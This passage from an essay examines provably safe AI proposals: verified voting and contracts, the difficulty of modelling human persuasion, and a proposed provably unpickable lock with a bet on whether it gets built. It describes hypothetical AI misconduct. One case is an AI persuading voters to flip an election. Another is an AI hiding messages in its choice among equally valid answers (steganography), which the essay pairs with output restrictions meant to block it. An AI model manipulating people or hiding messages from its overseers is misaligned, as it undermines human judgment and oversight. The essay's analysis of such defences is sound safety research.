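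Szabo replied that law is the other important defence, because millions of people have refined it over more than a thousand years and tested it in real disputes. He also imagined a world in which software ignores the output of any program that has broken its stated conditions. This is close to a provable contract. A lawyer in the discussion objected that the law is full of backdoors "called legislators", since Congress can override almost any rule that judges make. Provable meta-contracts have a similar backdoor by design, because people can vote to change a contract, and an AI that cannot break the contract can still try to persuade the voters.

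### What a correct count proves

Dai returned to the subject in August 2024, in the comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post. The post had proposed formalizing the rules of money, contracts, voting and government, and enforcing them with secure hardware. Dai said he didn't think anyone understood human values well enough to do that.

Omohundro agreed that important philosophical questions remain, but said people shouldn't try to solve them all now. He was more worried that AI would soon attack voting, banking and communication, and he wanted rules that provably withstand specified classes of attack. For the longer term, he suggested formalizing methods such as quadratic voting and prediction markets, so that people could be confident that a system implements them.

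In quadratic voting, casting n votes on an issue costs n² credits. Someone with 100 credits can cast ten votes on one issue or five on each of four. A programmer could prove that the announced totals match the votes cast and that no account overspent. But a person who secretly controls ten accounts can cast 100 votes on one issue for 1,000 credits, instead of the 10,000 they would cost from a single account. The method therefore depends on something like a personhood credential, and shares its weakness to people who sell their keys.

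In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. A proof can show that the market pays the right traders once it has a result, but somebody has to report the result. Reporting is easy for an election and harder for a question such as whether a policy worked.

People also have to choose the voting rule, and the choice can decide the winner. Suppose that 100 voters rank three candidates:

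| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

If the candidate with the most first choices wins, A is elected with 40 votes. If the last-placed candidate, B, is eliminated and B's votes pass to those voters' next choice, C beats A by 60 to 40. If the winner is whoever beats each rival head to head, B wins, by 60 to 40 against A and 65 to 35 against C. Three programs, each provably correct for one of these rules, would therefore elect three different candidates.

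Dai called Omohundro's suggestion "a much lower level of ambition" than the post's. He thought this made it more feasible but said it did not address AI-made bioweapons or his own question about persuasion. Both objections seem right. A correct tally neither stops a laboratory from making a virus nor protects voters' judgment. If one side leads by 505,000 votes to 495,000, an AI could reverse the result by persuading 5,001 of that side's voters to switch, and the count would still be provably correct.

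Dai therefore didn't see how the agenda could be an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro answered that the modest steps are only the first stage, since nobody can fully trust a formal social contract until the hardware that enforces it is unbreakable. He had signed an open letter calling for a pause and would welcome one, but he thought people should use the extra time to build provable safety. He also pointed out that hackers at a conference that week had found flaws in American voting machines, and that there was no time to fix them. Proofs about the machines' software would be valuable even if they were incomplete. Dai then asked whether any expert in formal methods expected to be able to define these classes of attack soon, given that cryptographers had needed decades to define much simpler ideas.

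Beyond honest vote counting, the 2023 paper describes contracts that make each party bear the consequences of harming others, which could remove the incentive to act selfishly. For instance, two rival companies might each be willing to limit their computing if the other did too. Chips that enforced both limits together would let them agree without trusting each other. This is one of the better social uses of the hardware, because a computing limit is a number that a chip can check. But the paper also says that no amount of technical safety work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence captures its national government.

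Omohundro's description of a stable future leaves Dai's question open. People would have total freedom as long as they didn't harm other people or the infrastructure, but somebody would still have to decide whether persuading someone to give up a house or a political opinion counts as harm.

### Modelling the people who listen

Omohundro also wants social mechanisms that are not "vulnerable to manipulative interactions". Proving this would require a model of how people respond to what they read. Ammann had written that guaranteed safe AI is meant for systems that may be unsafe to talk to, because they could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter who had studied program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from specifications, strongly expected the approach to fail at this, and asked her how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology or write a specification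 that forbids exploiting it.

Over-approximation worked for the warehouse robot because people's bodies limit how fast they can run. Nobody knows a comparable limit on how far a message can change someone's mind. A model that allowed every possible reaction to a message would be sound, but it would always include a reader persuaded to do something terrible, so the verifier would reject every message.

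The nearest thing to an answer in Ammann's post is to restrict what the AI can say, which avoids having to model the listener. She was discussing steganography, or hiding messages inside innocent-looking output. If a scheduling problem has 1,024 equally good solutions, an AI can hide 10 bits of information in its choice among them. A hundred such answers could carry 1,000 bits, enough for a short sentence. She would require a proof that the solution is correct and unique. The AI can then either give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where this is too strict, she would accept an upper limit on how much freedom the AI has in choosing its answer.

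This would work well for finding the prime factors of a number, because there is only one right answer, but not for a history lesson or a letter of advice, which a writer can word in many acceptable ways. The commenter had anticipated such a restriction and asked what fraction of economically valuable work it would allow. Parts of engineering and mathematics might qualify, but teaching, counselling and journalism would not. The restriction also would not protect a social media site from the terrorists' bots, because the people who run them have no reason to submit their messages to a verifier.

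## A mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked

A door lock is a small machine made of familiar materials. Persuasion can't open it, and nearly everyone agrees about what it is for, so it avoids most of the difficulties with DNA, traffic and voters. It is also the smallest physical example the advocates have proposed, and two people have bet money on it.

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro quoted the Lock-Picking Lawyer, who opens locks on video, as saying that security is only as good as its weakest link. They concluded that physical security must be provable to withstand a superintelligent adversary. A year later, the post *Provably Safe AI* by Goldhaber and Omohundro included a mechanical lock as the eighth of its fourteen projects. The project is to simulate mechanical locks and the ways of picking them, verify human designs, and have AI create new ones that "provably cannot be opened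 by mechanical picking". The seventh project would supply the background for this, a formal model of everything that mechanical engineers use in their designs, but neither project defines picking.

### Five pins

A common door lock has a cylinder, called the plug, that must turn for the door to open. Spring-loaded pins reach from the body of the lock into the plug and hold it still. Each pin has two pieces, one on top of the other. The right key lifts every pin until the gap between its pieces lines up with the edge of the plug, which can then turn.

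Suppose a lock has five pins and a key can lift each of them to six heights. That makes 6⁵ = 7,776 possible keys. Suppose also that the maker chose the owner's key at random, and that an attacker can only insert a whole key and see whether it turns. A wrong key then rules out nothing except itself, which gives a simple theorem:

An attacker who tries N different keys opens the lock with probability N/7,776.

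At ten seconds a key, trying them all would take 21.6 hours, which sounds reassuring for a front door.

Real locks have loose tolerances. The holes for the pins are never perfectly in line, so when an attacker gently twists the plug, one pin jams before the others. The attacker lifts that pin with a thin tool until the plug gives very slightly, which means the pin is at the right height. Then another pin jams, and the attacker does the same. With five pins and six possible heights per pin, the lock takes at most 5 × 6 = 30 trials, or five minutes at the same speed.

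Adding pins does little to prevent picking. A lock with ten pins has 60,466,176 possible keys, but a picker who can test each pin separately needs at most 60 trials. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI provers to save effort in the same way, by splitting a large search into small independent ones.

The proof of the first theorem is valid, but it covers only adversaries who try whole keys, and the burglar doesn't. Replacing 7,776 with 30 would not fix the theorem, because the lock can be opened in other ways. Omohundro mentions that many front doors are vulnerable to a bump key, a key filed down at every position. The attacker inserts it and taps it with a mallet, and the upper pieces of the pins jump clear of the plug for an instant. This takes no skill and no search through pin heights.

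### Keeping the answer away from the keyhole

Today's locks sense the key's shape in the same place that they check whether it is correct. Omohundro proposes separating these two jobs so that an attacker can't reach any part of the lock that carries information about the correct key.

One way to formalize this is to write obs(k, m) for everything an attacker can see, hear or feel after performing the manipulation m on a lock whose correct key is k. The lock then has to meet two conditions:

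- For any two keys k and k′, and any manipulation m that opens neither lock, obs(k, m) = obs(k′, m).
- No manipulation opens the lock for more than one key.

The first condition defeats the pin-by-pin method, because an attacker learns nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. The second rules out bumping. If the lock also resets itself after each attempt, the N/7,776 limit extends to every manipulation in the model. The limit comes from counting, so it doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, as the security of digital signatures does. Omohundro points out that information-theoretic cryptography has the same advantage, though it is less convenient to use.

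Requiring exact equality is unrealistic because two metal locks with different keys never feel exactly alike. A realistic proof would need a limit on how much each attempt reveals. Identifying one key among 7,776 takes log₂ 7,776, or about 12.9, bits of information. If every failed attempt leaked a tenth of a bit through sound or vibration, about 130 attempts could in principle reveal the key.

A designer could also make the lock jam after ten wrong keys, which would give a guesser about a 0.13% chance of opening it. But anyone with ten wrong keys could then lock the owner out, much as an attacker can disable a chip by setting off its tamper sensors.

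### What counts as picking

A commenter under the post asked whether a pick could be a key-shaped electronic device with pressure sensors and cuts that change depth. Such a tool could go through the 30 trials by itself. Omohundro answered that any formal security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers, and different situations call for different classes. For the most secure infrastructure, he would want a proof against any agent that obeys the laws of physics.

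The class of all attacks allowed by physics is too broad for a lock, because it includes drilling. The definition of picking has to exclude drilling but include tools that nobody has built yet, and physics doesn't determine where to draw that line. Someone could hold a strong magnet against the door to move the pins, or freeze the lock until its springs stiffen. People would have to decide whether these methods are mechanical, and how much damage turns picking into breaking. These judgments are not formalized, though they are far smaller than deciding what counts as harm to a human body.

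The commenter thought a proof would be worth having anyway, because it would narrow the argument to whether the proof is correct and whether it proves the right thing.

### The bet

Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000 against the lock, at odds of up to 10 to 1, in the same comment as his exercise about Esvelt's laboratory. He predicted that either nobody would attempt the project or it would fail at design or manufacture, or produce a lock that could be picked. He called it "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach", meaning a small question on which the larger disagreement depends.

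One of the advocates agreed about the crux and staked $1,000 against the $10,000. This was apparently Goldhaber, since the person wrote as a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and Omohundro had declined to bet. According to the discussion under *Provably Safe AI*, they settled on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design for a mechanical lock, if the verification does not show that the lock resists mechanical picking, or if fewer than three consistent copies exist.
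- If the lock gets past that stage, the advocate wins at the end of 2027 if experts have made credible attempts to pick it and failed, for example in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon. Hatfield-Dodds wins if someone succeeds.
- If it is unclear whether anyone produced the lock, or if nobody makes a credible attempt to pick it, each of them gives half his stake to a charity they both accept.

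The advocate at first questioned the need for three copies, because even one prototype would have been an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds replied that a lock someone can make only once is not usable. Spare copies would also help if a contestant bent a part a few hours into the challenge and the real key stopped working.

He added that pickers should see the design beforehand, as they can with today's locks, because a secret design might be harder to study without being harder to pick. He also wanted the proof to cover at least 1,000 distinct keys. That minimum is low if trying every key counts as picking. At ten seconds per key, a contestant could try 1,000 keys in under three hours, while a million would take 116 days.

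Another reader suggested that the two sides of the bet first define picking. The reader thought it should probably count if a custom device opened the lock without damage, using a mechanical trick that nobody familiar with traditional lock-picking would expect, but not if a robot arm took the master key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Someone else objected that any definition would have unforeseen holes, and that finding a good definition was much of the difficulty the bet was about. This person preferred to let a trusted third party judge whether the definition in the eventual proof was adequate. The first reader still wanted a loose discussion to make sure both sides meant roughly the same thing.

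The bettors chose Raemon, one of the people who run the forum LessWrong, as arbiter. He said he wasn't well informed about the field and would probably defer to a majority vote of his team.

This is a sensible way to settle a bet, since the arbiters can examine the actual design and the actual attack before deciding. But the people writing a provable contract have to fix the definition before anyone attacks, and the machine then applies it as written, even if they meant something else.

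### If nobody builds it

Omohundro declined to bet because he was saying that these projects should happen, not predicting that they would. He didn't claim they were easy, but he saw no huge barriers.

The advocate who did bet later wrote that his estimate of success had fallen below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project combining physical and digital security to start within six months, and none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how much AI help alone might achieve. At 10 to 1 odds, he would break even if the probability of success were 1 in 11 (about 9.1%), so by then the bet was roughly even for him at best. As of July 2026, neither bettor had announced a result in the discussion.

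If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, he will have earned the money, since he named that outcome in his prediction. But the lack of an attempt would be weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a competent team could build one. If there was a 90% chance that nobody would try if the lock is feasible, and a 95% chance if it isn't, then the lack of an attempt should lower the observer's estimate only to about 49%.

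If no one finds the lock worth the effort, that would suggest little demand for proofs of this kind. Larger projects would look less likely too, since a lock costs far less than a power grid. Hatfield-Dodds later called the agenda "vaporware", though he said he would love to see a demonstration project and perhaps lose his bet. A supporter thought this was unfair because no researcher they knew of had promised significant projects for 2024, and several planned to work on concepts until AI tools could write most of the formal models and code.

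A failed attempt would be more informative. If the provers could not finish the proof, the model may have been too complicated. If someone picked a lock with a correct proof, engineers could find out which premise was false. If nobody at Defcon could pick the lock, that would be good evidence that its model included the methods experts know, but Tegmark and Omohundro don't consider such tests enough against a superintelligent attacker.

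Ordinary lock designers already run experiments of this kind. Freezenet's *Works By Design ‘Unpickable’ Lock Picked By Georgia Jim* covers an engineer on YouTube who built a lock he hoped nobody could pick and explained in detail how it worked. Georgia Jim then picked it. The article describes the outcome as a win for both sides, because the designer can use the feedback to make a stronger lock.

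The engineer had an argument for his lock but no formal proof, so his failure does not refute the project. Omohundro believes that when a programmer has a correct argument in mind, formalizing it should take only modest extra work. He cites estimates that a formal proof is about 4 to 10 times as long as the informal version. The same may be true of locks. Writing the engineer's argument in Lean could have exposed a missing step, but not a false belief about how the metal parts move, because he would have entered that belief as an axiom.

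### The completeness theorem and a piece of metal

The advocates also make a general argument that doesn't depend on anyone building the lock. They infer from Gödel's completeness theorem that every safety property without a proof can be violated, which would mean that a lock nobody could ever prove secure must have a flaw.

The theorem is about first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "for every" and "there exists". It can be stated as follows:

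If a statement is true in every model of a set of axioms, then it has a proof from those axioms.

A "model" here is any mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms, not the world model in guaranteed safe AI. So if a statement has no proof, it is false in at least one of these structures.

Suppose the axioms about a lock describe its pins and the springs that push them down, but not how strong the springs are. Some locks that satisfy these axioms have springs so weak that a light tap opens them, so we can't prove from the axioms that the lock resists tapping. The lack of a proof reveals a gap in the description, but the real lock may still have springs strong enough to resist tapping.

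The opposite error is more dangerous. If the axioms include the assumption that the pin holes are perfectly in line, there may be a proof that nobody can pick the lock pin by pin, and it would be true of every structure that satisfies the axioms. But the holes in the lock on the door are slightly out of line, so that lock does not satisfy the axioms and the proof does not apply to it. Somebody has to measure the holes to discover this.

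Tegmark and Omohundro also rely on the premise that even the largest computers have a finite number of states. For one finite machine with completely known rules, their conclusion is correct and doesn't depend on Gödel's work. A program can start from the machine's initial state and list every state that inputs can lead to, until no new ones appear. If the list includes an unsafe state, the inputs that led there are an attack; otherwise, the list is a proof of safety.

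The premise matters because the inference can fail for machines with unlimited memory. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some truths cannot be proved from any given consistent, clearly specified set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic. One such truth may be that a certain program with unlimited memory never opens a gate. The completeness theorem then guarantees a structure that satisfies the axioms and in which the program does open the gate, but only after more steps than any ordinary whole number, so no attacker could exploit it.

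Even for a finite lock, the existence of an attack doesn't mean anyone will find it. The statement "nobody without the key can open this lock" is false for the five-pin lock, because a burglar might guess the right key on the first try. It is also false for a digital lock with a 256-bit key, although no attacker could search through that many keys. A useful specification therefore has to limit the number of attempts or the chance of success.

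Describing a metal lock in a finite model also requires choosing how precisely to record its parts. If each of the five pins can move 5 millimetres and the model records its position to the nearest hundredth of a millimetre, there are 500⁵, or about 31 trillion, combinations of positions, before counting speeds or tools. If the model records only the six heights that a key can produce, there are 7,776 combinations and the proof is quick, but the model leaves out the tiny misalignments that a lockpicker feels for. Omohundro's branch-and-bound method could handle many positions at once, so a proof using the finer model may still be feasible.

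A designer might want one theorem that covers locks with any finite number of pins. The restriction to finite cases makes such a general proof harder, because Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950) implies that no proof system can prove every statement that is true in all finite structures without also proving false ones. *(AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses this theorem to argue that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly capable AI systems infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time. The advocates can fairly reply that they need only one lock with a proof and can reject all the others, so they don't need an algorithm that judges every possible system.

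The remaining part of the argument is still good advice. If a lock seems secure but its security doesn't follow from its description, the designer should find out which fact missing from the description keeps it shut, because an attacker may be able to change that fact. Omohundro would like a precise measure of how likely an adversary is to violate a physical assumption, but he doesn't think the philosophical groundwork for one exists yet.

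### Better provers

In 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro wrote that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at human PhD level in about two years. *Asking the Right Question*, from April 2026, describes formal methods as far more practical in the era of AI agents than five years earlier. It notes that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by proving theorems in Lean. The olympiad is for school students, so this result alone doesn't show that AI has reached PhD level, but the advocates were right to expect provers to improve quickly.

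Goldhaber and Omohundro's post also described a hopeful scenario, not a forecast, in which people would adapt an open AI model during 2025 to write verified software and hardware. Software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear, and chipmakers would produce provably secure chips for every function. Provers have improved, but the secure infrastructure has not followed, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that vulnerabilities have not disappeared.

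Dickson had expected such a gap. The fourth limitation in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* is that major AI support for formal solutions to serious AI threats will come with superintelligence, if it comes at all, because the hardest work is in modelling and specification. The achievements that *Asking the Right Question* cites for Lean are consistent with this, since none of them required measuring a physical part such as a spring. They include a library of more than 1.6 million lines of formal mathematics and Amazon's verification of Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what.

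For the lock, though, Dickson's view looks too pessimistic, because modelling one needs no new science. An AI system could write the simulation and search for tool movements that open the lock, while engineers changed the design until the search failed. A prover could then try to show that no tool movement opens the modelled lock. Expert pickers would attack real copies, and the modellers would learn from each success what they had left out. People would still have to make and measure the metal parts and decide what counts as picking, but none of this requires superintelligence. A proved lock would show that AI can help with modelling as well as with proofs, but it would not refute Dickson, who was writing about serious AI threats.

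Another commenter estimated that the whole list of projects would take at least a five-to-ten-year Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI. Omohundro replied that AI would do most of the work. The commenter accepted this but expected changing people's habits and replacing physical infrastructure to cause the delays. Even if a manufacturer could download a proved lock design in seconds, somebody would still have to fit the new lock to every front door.

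Hatfield-Dodds said in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that he is broadly a fan of using AI to build formally verified tools, but that this is no substitute for working on AI safety. Better provers don't settle that disagreement, but they make it harder to blame the missing lock on inadequate tools. If nobody has attempted one by the end of 2027, the more likely explanations will be that few people want a proved lock, or that people who tried to define picking found it harder than they expected.
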